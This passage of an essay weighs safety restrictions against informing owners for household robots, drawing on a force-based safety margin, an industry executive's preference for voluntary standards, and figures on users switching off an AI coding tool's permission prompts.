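The case for restricting the robot is that information has to reach the right person, who must remember it and still be paying attention. Children and guests will probably never read the manual. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that the robot should fall back on simple, recognisable behaviour outside the conditions in which its maker has tested it. For contact with people, they define a safety margin:

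margin = 1 − contact force / permitted force

If the limit is 100 newtons and the robot predicts a force of 70 newtons, the margin is 0.30. Because predictions can be wrong, the robot would use a pessimistic estimate of the margin, set so the real margin falls below it in at most, say, 5% of test trials. It would act only if that estimate was above zero. The researchers also want tests of whether the robot becomes less cautious when it has better information, which would partly answer the objection that restrictions make robots useless.

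*Le Fil Robotique* reports that Peggy Johnson, chief executive of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, prefers voluntary, industry-led standards to binding regulation. Her company would have to pay for compliance, so it has a financial interest in the choice. But detailed rules written now could also be a poor fit for future robots.

Safety should depend mainly on restrictions, rather than on informing the owner, when a failure could injure someone or when the person at risk has not agreed to the risk. The evidence that people miss rare dangers is stronger than the evidence that information keeps them alert, although the best figures come from software. If only the owner's property is at stake, the case for informing them and letting them choose is stronger. An owner who knows that the robot drops one vase in five may still let it carry a cheap one.

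People may switch off restrictions that constantly interrupt them. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed its permission requests or told it to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. If a robot asks for permission to move every cup, its owner will probably look for a way to switch off the requests too. Manufacturers could let owners switch off the questions about cups but not the limits on force or on carrying boiling water near a child.
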